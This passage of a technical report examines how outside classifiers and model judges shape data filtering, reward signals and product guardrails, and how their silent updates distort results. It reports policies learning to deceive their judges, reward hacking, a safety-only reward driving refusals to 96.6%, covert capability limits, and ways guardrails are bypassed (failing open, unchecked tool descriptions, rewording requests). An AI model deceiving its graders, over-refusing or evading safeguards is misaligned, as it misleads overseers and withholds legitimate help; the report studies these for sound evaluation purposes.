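An invented example shows how errors can then look like successes. Of 100,000 documents, 4,000 contain open abuse and 1,000 contain coded abuse that the tool misses. Another 2,000 are harmless but in a dialect that the tool mistakes for abuse. The tool flags 6,000 documents, and the developer removes them. A perfect filter would instead have removed the 5,000 abusive documents and kept the dialect. If each model writes text in the same proportions as it read, 10,000 outputs look like this:

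| Training text | Outputs the tool flags | Outputs that are abusive | Harmless outputs in the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| Filtered with the tool | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Filtered perfectly | 211 | 0 | 211 |

When the tool measured toxicity, its own filter appeared to have removed all of it, and the perfect filter scored worse. A developer relying on that measurement would not see the abuse that remained or the loss of the dialect.

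Real models do not copy their training text this exactly, and Perspective's errors are less consistent. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues confirmed that filtering had reduced toxicity. Perspective's scores became misleading mainly after strong filtering, when people judged most of the outputs that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective's scores also suggested that this model was more likely to respond with toxic text to tweets in African American English than to those in White-aligned English (22% against 14%), but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

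Cruder filters, such as word lists, can also make a dataset look cleaner than it is when the same kind of filter is used to check it. *What's In My Big Data?* checked C4, which had already been filtered with a word list, and found 0.01% of documents toxic using a word list and 5.75% using a separate classifier. The true figure may be lower than 5.75%, because one wrongly flagged sentence was enough to count a whole document as toxic.

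No one knows how much circular evaluation has distorted published results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the full loop is qualitative. The human ratings from Welbl and colleagues are the best measurement of part of the loop, but they cover small models from 2021.

### Many developers, one filter

If many developers use the same filter, their models may all have the same gaps. Suppose three developers each have a filter that misses 10% of a certain kind of harmful page. If the filters err independently, one such page in 1,000 gets past all three, compared with one in ten if the developers share a filter. The same arithmetic applies to harmless pages that a filter wrongly removes.

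There is good evidence that developers share filters. *EngGPT2* (2026) and Apertus both include FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier removed about 92% of the original dataset. Apertus also includes a version of DCLM's data filtered by the same classifier. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) takes about 4.28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Nemotron-CC, a dataset that Nvidia sorted into five quality tiers with a group of classifiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists several parts of Nemotron-CC, including translated pages from the release in which Nvidia found adverts and conversations that had been rated too highly. Unless someone cleans such pages first, a developer that uses them trains its model on another company's filtering errors.

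The evidence that the resulting models share blind spots is weaker. Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. showed that a filter's judgements affect the model trained on its output, so shared gaps are plausible, but neither team compared developers who share a filter with developers who do not. Mixing datasets should reduce shared gaps, since a page missing from one may be present in another. Apertus, for example, uses both the strict version of FineWeb-Edu and a more lenient one that keeps roughly a third of the original data.

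### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some newer filters remove knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, rather than offensive language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists seven studies on preventing unsafe capabilities by selecting pretraining data, six of them from 2025. The approach is particularly attractive for models that anyone can download, because users can train away a model's refusals but have a harder time restoring knowledge it never had. Perspective doesn't help with this kind of filtering, because a polite, clearly written explanation of how to grow a dangerous virus is not toxic in Jigsaw's sense. Researchers have therefore had to build their own classifiers.

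Researchers who build their own classifier can still depend on outside models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents a filter that marks individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as text to forget or to keep. The researchers trained the filter themselves, but models from three companies influenced it. About a quarter of its 128,000 labelled documents came from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset selected by a classifier that had learned from Meta's Llama. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled these documents. To get from labelled documents to labelled tokens, the researchers used Google's Gemma and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features.

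The final test set consisted entirely of FineWeb-Edu pages, so a good result on it shows agreement with the labelling models rather than with human experts. The same is true of FineWeb-Edu's own classifier. The dependence is inherited, like that of Olmo 3's quality filter on GPT-4. The researchers would need Claude or a substitute only to label more examples, for instance to extend the filter to another subject.

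## Outside classifiers and judges as reward signals

A pretraining filter scores each document once, and the document stays as it is. In reinforcement learning, a classifier scores text the model has just written, and training then makes the model write more of whatever scored well.

### How a score trains a model

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the score for each of its answers the "reward". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as the rewards.

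Many recent recipes compare answers within a group. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the update depends on how each one did relative to the others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Olmo 3* leaves out the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards barely differ.

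### Where an outsider supplies the reward

Toxicity researchers have used Perspective as a reward since at least 2022. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 on 85,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and rewarded continuations that Perspective scored as harmless. Measured with Perspective again, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. This evaluation is circular, but a human comparison supported the direction of the result. People found the trained model's text less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, with no clear winner in the rest. Lu and colleagues note that they queried Perspective from January to May 2022 and got whatever version Jigsaw was hosting. Without version numbers, nobody can now tell whether the reward changed during those five months.

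*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the policy according to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. With these sentence-level rewards, the worst of four continuations scored 0.081 on average, compared with 0.130 when the policy got one reward for the whole text. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) still used 1 minus the Perspective score as its reward. Recent recipes tend to specify language models and downloadable reward models instead.

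An outside model can also supply the preference labels. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had 17 models write 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed the instruction. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models, so it graded some of its own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a common version of the dataset, in which the highest-scoring of the four answers to each instruction is labeled as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

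Some newer models still inherit a dependence on GPT-4 through UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled in 2023. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which presents a model for business use, lists UltraFeedback among the sources for its own reward models.

Other teams download a finished reward model. For uncontroversial topics, *Apertus* took its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama model further trained on 26 million preference pairs. *IntentionReasoner* (2025), a system that rewrites risky requests before a chatbot answers them, used a reward model based on the same Skywork model. The two projects may therefore share its errors.

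For *Olmo 3*, the reward depended on the task. Simple rules checked answers to maths problems, and test programs checked code. Ordinary chat can't be checked this way, so Qwen3-32B graded it from 0 to 1. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model. The developers ran their own copy of Qwen, but they also used an OpenAI-hosted GPT model to label some of their preference data.

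The smaller model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) learned from written advice rather than a numerical score. A Qwen judge read each answer together with the project's charter and suggested how to follow the charter more closely. Training then moved the model towards the answers it would give with that advice. The developers also tested a version in which the model reflected on its own answers, without an outside judge. This version had a higher win rate on the charter (73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen), but maths performance fell by about 3%, so they chose Qwen.

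A judge that runs on a provider's servers is the most exposed, because the provider can replace the model or add safeguards that make it refuse to grade some answers.

### Why training amplifies a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier overrates one answer in 100. A filter that uses it lets through about 1% of documents by mistake. In reinforcement learning with groups of eight, about 8% of groups contain an overrated answer, and each update makes such answers more common. Once they make up 10% of the policy's output, 57% of groups contain at least one. A classifier's error rate on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on text from a policy trained on its scores.

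A classifier can also cause trouble when its labels are right, if the reward leaves something out. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers used their own safety classifier as the only reward for a small model. According to a separate judge, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. But refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test made up mostly of harmful requests, because refusing is safe and the reward did not favour useful answers. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals reduced refusals to 5.3% and safe answers to 86.5%. A second safety classifier rated 98.1% of this model's answers safe, so the size of the measured improvement depends on which grader is used.

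Liu and colleagues studied how a policy exploits its judge. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. They then used each judge to train several policies. When the judges scored answers directly, most policies eventually got the maximum reward from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

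When the researchers read answers from a policy trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, they found that it had learned to deceive judges rather than to write well. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also rated their policies highly. The policy's answers also won about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

A second language model is therefore not always an independent check. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports a milder case, in which training with a reward model had led a policy to write longer answers. Language model judges scored this policy highest among those trained the same way, but human experts consistently ranked it low.

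### How rescaled scores reverse a preference

Many rewards combine several scores, and a change in one of them can then alter the balance. Take an invented reward

R = H − λs

where *H* is helpfulness, *s* is an outside classifier's toxicity score, and the developer has set the weight λ to 0.6. Answer A has a helpfulness of 0.80 and a toxicity of 0.30. Answer B is less helpful, at 0.70, but also less toxic, at 0.10. B wins by 0.64 to 0.62.

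Now the provider updates the classifier, and all toxicity scores shrink by a third. A's toxicity falls to 0.20 and B's to about 0.07, so A's overall score is 0.68 and B's is 0.66. Training now favours the more toxic answer, just as if the developer had cut λ from 0.6 to 0.4. A scores 0.10 higher than B on helpfulness and originally scored 0.20 higher on toxicity, so the two answers tie when λ is 0.5, and any shrinkage of more than a sixth reverses the result.

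Whether a change matters depends on what happens to the differences within the group:

| Change in the toxicity scores | Reward for A | Reward for B | A's reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| Both rise by 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Both shrink by a third | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.01 |
| A and B swap scores | 0.74 | 0.52 | +0.11 |

A uniform rise in the scores cancels out because it raises the average by the same amount. Shrinking the toxicity scores does not cancel out, because the helpfulness scores stay the same. A change that reorders the answers does not cancel out either.

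Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a rescaling of the whole reward, but not a rescaling of a single term. It can also make a reversal by a small margin count as much as one by a large margin. In this group of two, shrinking the scores would move A's advantage from −1 to +1, even though the rewards differ by only 0.02.

A uniform shift in scores matters if the reward contains a threshold. In the combined reward from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, an answer labelled unsafe gets −10 or less, however helpful it is. A small shift that changes an answer's label to unsafe can therefore lower its reward by more than 10 points.

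Real training may be less sensitive than the invented example, which starts close to the tipping point. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Amazon with two sets of yes-or-no criteria, one for all answers (weighted 0.3) and one specific to each question (weighted 0.7). Changing the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, which is like shrinking the general scores to about a quarter of their size, moved each of three helpfulness measures by less than one point.

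When the team dropped the general criteria entirely, duplicate recommendations rose from 1.6% to 13.2% and invented product numbers from 7.7% to 29.5%. Helpfulness stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only the main score would have missed both increases.

### Changes during a run and between runs

Comparing answers within a group gives some protection against classifier changes during a run, as long as the same version scores the whole group. If the classifier changes partway through a group, the answers scored later can get an undeserved bonus. In the example above, a drop of 0.05 in toxicity scores adds 0.03 to the reward, more than the gap between A and B.

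Other training methods are less protected against a change in scoring. *Quark* keeps scored answers in a pool and sorts old and new ones together into five tiers. If every score became more favourable midway through training, new answers would rank above equally good old ones. Wu and colleagues compared each reward with a learned prediction of it, so after the same change every answer would look better than expected until the prediction adjusted.

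When the toxicity scores in the example shrink, the average reward for the two answers rises from 0.63 to 0.67. The developer might see this as progress and even welcome the change.

Still, a single run is short, so the classifier is unlikely to be updated during it. Reinforcement learning took about 15 days for the smaller *Olmo 3* reasoning model, and six days when the developers repeated it with faster software. A project with many runs over several months is more likely to span an update. If the update falls between runs, each model is trained to one standard, but the developer may attribute a difference caused by the classifier to new data or a new method.

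Even when developers choose to change a judge, the effect can be hard to separate from that of other changes. *Olmo 3* tried to improve an older recipe for preference data by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updating the set of models that wrote the answers. The results got no better and in some cases worse. The developers suspect the new set of models, which were mostly so capable that preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. That is plausible, since results improved once they made sure to include weaker answers, but the judge had changed at the same time and may have contributed. If OpenAI had changed the judge silently, the developers would have had no reason to consider it as a possible cause.

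Saved preference labels don't change during a training run, but a dataset can still mix labels from different judges. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared pairs originally labelled by GPT-4 with new pairs labelled by another model, PairRM. It relabelled the old pairs with PairRM so that one standard applied to both. A team can do this only if it kept the answers and still has access to a suitable judge.

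### Experiments with different judges

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a silent change during training. The closest evidence, from experiments that swapped judges on purpose, is mixed.

The most reassuring result is from *QUBRIC*, which trained the same model three times with the same prompts and criteria but a different judge each time. Two of the judges were open Qwen models, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic hosts. The table gives scores on two parts of Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, and on a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

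| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three judges improved the model by similar amounts, though Claude rewarded longer answers, so more answers reached the length limit. The similarity is surprising because the judges make opposite kinds of error. When people checked 100 verdicts, they found that Qwen3-235B had wrongly passed 16 answers and wrongly failed one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. The people could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them. Comparing answers within a group probably helped, since it cancels any strictness that applies equally to all of them. The team attributes the similarity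 to its criteria, which spelled out what to look for and left little to the judge's discretion. A vaguer instruction, such as "rate the quality of this answer", would leave the judge more discretion.

The same project shows how much a new judge version can matter when its effects don't cancel out. The team had been evaluating its models with Claude Sonnet 4 and switched to Sonnet 4.6 after Anthropic retired the older model. The untrained baseline's score on legal reasoning fell from 54.0 to 37.1, though the baseline hadn't changed. The measured benefit of training also shrank, from 8.9 points to 4.2. The team knew about the switch and rescored every model in the later comparisons. If an alias had silently moved to the new version, an old score of 54 and a new one of 41 would have looked like a model getting worse.

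A judge's behavior can also change without a change of model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions and varied the format of the judge's output. With the stronger of two judges, scores from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although most of the gains were small and the judge was less accurate when it gave scores. This is probably because finer scores separate answers that would otherwise tie, and a group of answers with identical rewards gives the policy no training signal. The developer controls the output format, but a change to it is as easy to leave out of the records as a change of model.

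In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, too, a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of the results of training with it. They built two reasoning judges from the same small Qwen model. One first learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and the other learned only from its scores. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b was almost equal, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Yet policies trained with the first judge learned to get very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, by deception in the case the researchers examined. Policies trained with the second scored well only with their own judge. A provider's update could therefore leave a judge's agreement with old labels almost unchanged and still produce a very different model. To check for this, a developer would have to repeat at least part of the training with the new version and have people read the results.

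## Outside classifiers as guardrails in deployed products

When a provider updates a classifier that supplies a reward signal, the effect appears in the next model that a developer trains. An update to a guardrail can change what a product's users see on the same day. Outside guardrails reach a product in three ways:

1. The developer sends text to a separate moderation service and decides what to do with the result.
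2. The developer adjusts filters built into the cloud platform that hosts the model.
3. The model's provider runs its own classifiers on every request, and the developer cannot adjust or remove them.

| | Separate service | Platform filter | Provider's own classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's moderation service | Content filters on Microsoft's Azure | Classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
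| Who decides whether it runs | Developer | Developer, but Microsoft must approve switching it off | Anthropic |
| Who sets the threshold | Developer or OpenAI | Developer, from levels that Microsoft defines | Anthropic |
| Who retrains it | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |

### Calling a separate moderation service

OpenAI's moderation service scores and flags text in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts.

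The categories follow OpenAI's definitions, which may not match a developer's. For example, hateful text about chess players counts as harassment because chess players are not a protected group, so a developer who blocks only the "hate" category would let it through. Only six of the categories work on images. If a developer sends an image without text, the other seven return scores of 0, which are easy to mistake for a clean result even though the classifier did not check the image for those categories.

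OpenAI's warning about recalibration matters to developers who set their own thresholds. If a developer blocks anything that scores above 0.4 for violence and OpenAI retrains the classifier, 0.4 may no longer be the right threshold. OpenAI's sample code uses the alias omni-moderation-latest, so anyone who copies it gets each new version as it comes out.

Developers can request moderation scores in the same call as a model's answer. The model writes its answer regardless of the scores, so the developer has to check them before showing the answer to anyone. That is difficult in a chatbot that displays words as the model produces them, because the scores arrive only once the answer is finished. By then, the user may have read the harmful part.

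A product that blocks every flagged answer could end up hiding refusals, because a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model is refusing to help with. For models that use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, the service checks what the model sends to the tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description. Anyone who can write a tool's description can therefore show the model text that this check does not cover.

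### Adjusting a platform's filters

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, hosts models from OpenAI and others and filters their inputs and outputs. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure's classifiers rate text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Developers can block text rated low or above, medium or above, or only high, with separate settings for prompts and answers. Only customers Microsoft has approved can turn the filters off or set them to report severity without blocking.

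Microsoft assigns models a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 by default. To replace it, a developer specifies the categories, the severity levels and whether to block or annotate, then assigns the new guardrail to a specific model deployment.

Microsoft decides what counts as medium, so the filter's decisions can change even if a developer's settings stay the same. In a support thread from early 2026, jaehyung1.lee, a customer at LG Electronics, reported that Azure had started giving lower severity ratings to content it used to block. The customer could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate, had become less sensitive or was temporarily malfunctioning, and asked whether there was a change history. One customer's account does not establish what caused the change, but it illustrates the position of a team that notices a difference and has no version number to check it against.

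Microsoft had trained and tested the four main classifiers on eight languages and warned that quality might vary in others. The "medium" setting may therefore filter quite differently in Polish, which is not among the eight, than in English.

### When the check itself fails

Any outside classifier will sometimes be unavailable. When that happens, a product fails open if it continues without the check, and fails closed if it blocks the request until the check works again.

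When OpenAI's service cannot complete a check that a developer requested along with an answer, it returns an error in place of the scores. The response may still include the model's answer, so what happens next depends on the developer's code. OpenAI's Python example looks for the error and stops, which is called failing closed. Its Ruby example prints whatever came back. A careless program can fail open, letting the unchecked answer through, without anyone having chosen that behavior. In JavaScript, for instance, a program that looks for a flag in the error message gets the value "undefined", which a simple test treats as "not flagged".

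On Azure, Microsoft chose for its customers what would happen if the content filter was down or too slow. According to the 2024 documentation, the request would "still complete without content filtering". The response had a success status code and included an error message to indicate that the contents had not been filtered. A developer who didn't look for that message would have assumed that the filter had passed the text.

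Failing open is often reasonable. Suppose a product gets a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but is unavailable for one request in 1,000. The classifier misses about 1,000 harmful requests a day when it is working, and failing open lets through about nine more. Failing closed would stop those nine but would also turn away 990 harmless requests.

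The calculation assumes that outages happen at random, but an attacker would try to cause them. If a product skips the filter whenever it is slow, anyone who finds a kind of input that slows the filter down can bypass it at will. Nine harmful answers may also be too many if the model can help with something like a biological weapon. Failing closed is safer in both cases.

Failing closed also makes hidden dependence easier to notice. After Perspective shuts down, a forum that fails closed will stop accepting comments, and someone will find out why within hours. A forum that fails open could run for months without a toxicity filter.

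### How the classifiers around Fable 5 changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, with additional classifiers to make it safe for the public. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. In Anthropic's early data, this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

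A fourth restriction covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Willison (2026) quoted the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would give less effective help instead of handing the request to another model, so the response would presumably still have named Fable 5.

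The capability limits on Claude Fable 5 were an unusually clear case of hidden dependence, because Anthropic had designed them so that users would not notice. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But that traffic would have come mostly from people who build language models, some of whom might have hit the limits repeatedly. The critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

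Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for the original design. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. The point about visible safeguards is sound, but users cannot report a false positive they cannot see, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim that there were few.

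The next change came after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. When Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July, after a suspension prompted by US export controls, it had added a classifier trained to block this technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique probably does little by itself to stop an attacker.

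Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are very likely harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. The margin also limits what minor jailbreaks (prompts that trick a safeguard) can do, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the likely harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model so that it could release the rest of the model's abilities sooner.

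The margin for biology initially covered almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and dangerous work in biology often looks like useful work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

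Anthropic released that classifier in August. It had rewritten the rules that define which content to block, collected comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the rules. In tests across Anthropic's products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's fallback model.

The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, justified or not, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it did not publish how often the classifier misses such requests. Fable 5 became much more useful for questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

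The date of the change depended on where a developer had bought access. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* dates the new biology classifier to 6 August on Anthropic's own platforms. It states that the update would follow on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, which also sell access to Claude, but gives no date. Two teams could therefore have used Fable 5 in the same week with different biology classifiers.

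Developers requested the model as claude-fable-5 before and after each of these changes, so a team that logs the model's name still has no record of which classifiers checked its requests.

### When a guardrail blocks a model judge

Fable 5 can also act as a judge, for example by labeling training data or grading another model's answers. Anthropic's classifiers then affect the labels and grades. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the instruction to grade it is harmless.

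By default, a blocked request on the API produces no label. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response has the HTTP status code 200, which means success. Ordinary monitoring that counts failed calls therefore misses the block. The refusal appears only in a field called the stop reason, and the content is empty if the block came before the model had written anything. In batch jobs, where a developer submits many requests at once, a refused item is marked "succeeded". AWS documents the same form of refusal for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock. The model can also decline by itself in an ordinary text response, which checking the stop reason would not be enough to catch.

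Such a count captures only one of the two ways Azure's filters block content. In the 2024 version, a blocked prompt returned an error (status 400), while a blocked answer returned status 200 with "content_filter" as the reason for stopping.

A safety classifier concentrates missing labels in the most sensitive subjects. The same number of missing labels would do little harm if they were spread evenly. For example, a team might ask a hosted model to label 100,000 documents so that it can remove those containing dangerous biology. Of the 1,000 dangerous documents, the provider's classifier blocks 900, along with 600 harmless ones. Only 1.5% of the labels are missing, which looks like ordinary noise. If the team's code treats a missing label as "not dangerous", the filter keeps 90% of the dangerous documents. If the code treats it as "dangerous", the filter works much better, but the provider's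 classifier then determines most of the removals.

The same thing can distort an evaluation. Inspect is a tool for testing language models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero in Inspect, so it looks the same as a task the model tried and failed. A developer could conclude that a model is bad at biology when a classifier had stopped it from answering. Inspect can report refusals as errors instead, but this setting is off by default.

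The format of a judge's prompt can also trigger a block. Anthropic blocks requests that ask Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning, to make distillation harder. Common triggers include a "reasoning" field in structured output and a scratchpad section that the model fills in before it answers. Many grading prompts include one of these because developers want the judge to think before it gives a score. Anthropic recommends no fallback for these refusals and advises developers to change the prompt, for instance by asking for a short explanation. Rewording a prompt can also change the judge's labels, so a team that does this should check some of the new labels against old ones.

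### Labels from a second model

A developer can avoid most gaps by turning on fallbacks, but then some of the labels come from another model. In the simplest setup, Anthropic chooses that model based on the refusal category. It does not publish the full routing and may change its recommendations. A developer can instead choose up to three fallback models from Anthropic's list of permitted models. Either way, the response includes the name of the model that answered.

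A change in the guardrail can shift the data even if both models stay the same. Suppose a team uses Fable 5 to grade biology documents for harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the fallback model tends to grade them half a point lower. In July, 80% of the documents fall back, so the average grade is 0.4 points lower than if Fable 5 had graded them all. In August, the provider updates its classifier, and fallbacks on these documents drop by 85%, to 12%. The average is then only 0.06 points too low. The documents appear to have become 0.34 points more harmful, but only the share graded by each model has changed.

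Anthropic's results for Fable 5 show how much a fallback model can change a measurement. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 answers in its place. Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers that trigger this fallback, scores far higher on skills such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability. An outside tester who recorded only the name of the model requested could mistake the Fable 5 score for a finding about that model's abilities.

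The switch can also outlast the request that caused it. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, to avoid paying for another probable refusal. This should not affect a judge that gets each document in a new conversation. But if a team feeds it many documents in a single conversation, one virology paper could cause the second model to judge the documents that follow. Those later responses contain no marker of a switch, because no model declined the requests.

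Every response contains the information needed to catch this. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that statistics recorded under the requested model's name will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers. They recommend relying on the usage record instead, which lists each model that handled the request and covers later requests sent straight to the second model. A team that saves this record with each label can later separate the two models' labels, or have one model regrade the documents the other labelled.

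Developers also have to set fallbacks on each request, because there is no account-wide setting. Bricken and colleagues note that code for retries or background jobs often builds its own requests and can leave the fallback setting out. One pipeline can then produce some labels from Fable 5, some from a second model, and some missing labels. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for when the two counts diverge.

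## How a retrained classifier changes results at a fixed threshold

When a provider retrains a classifier, the classifier's scores for the same text change. Because each user's threshold stays the same, some inputs move to the other side of the threshold.

### Label churn and net change

Write s_v(x) for the score that version v of a classifier gives to an input x, and τ for the threshold. Version v flags x when

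s_v(x) > τ

Suppose the provider replaces version 1 with version 2. At the same τ, let *a* be the share of inputs that only version 1 flags and *b* the share that only version 2 flags. Then

label churn = a + b

net change in the flagged share = b − a

Monitoring only how much a filter flags shows the net change, which can be zero even when churn is large. Suppose the old and new classifiers each flag 100 of the same 1,000 comments, but only 60 comments are on both lists. Then *a* and *b* are both 4%, so churn is 8% and the net change is zero. The forum now publishes 40 comments it used to hold back and holds back 40 it used to publish.

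Churn, the share of items whose labels change, is never smaller than the net change in the flagged share, so a jump in the flagged share always means that labels have changed. Labels can also change while the flagged share stays steady, because newly flagged items can offset those that are no longer flagged.

When scores shift, the number of flags that change depends on how many inputs score close to the threshold. If every score drops by 0.05 and the threshold τ is 0.8, only inputs that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 lose their flag. On a forum with few comments in that range, few flags change.

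### Two and a half years of RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of how Perspective's scores change over time, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they used Perspective to rescore the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which it had scored before September 2020. They also rescored the full sentences the openings came from. An opening counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

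| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic openings | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of an opening | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so about 10% of all openings changed label. The paper's text gives the fall in toxic openings as 49%, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in its table work out to about 46%. The table's two columns have slightly different totals, but the difference is too small to explain the discrepancy.

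Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for an opening about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The old version had probably reacted to single words or parts of words. The new version also detected profanity inside longer words, such as "assloads", which raised one opening's score from 0.14 to 0.60.

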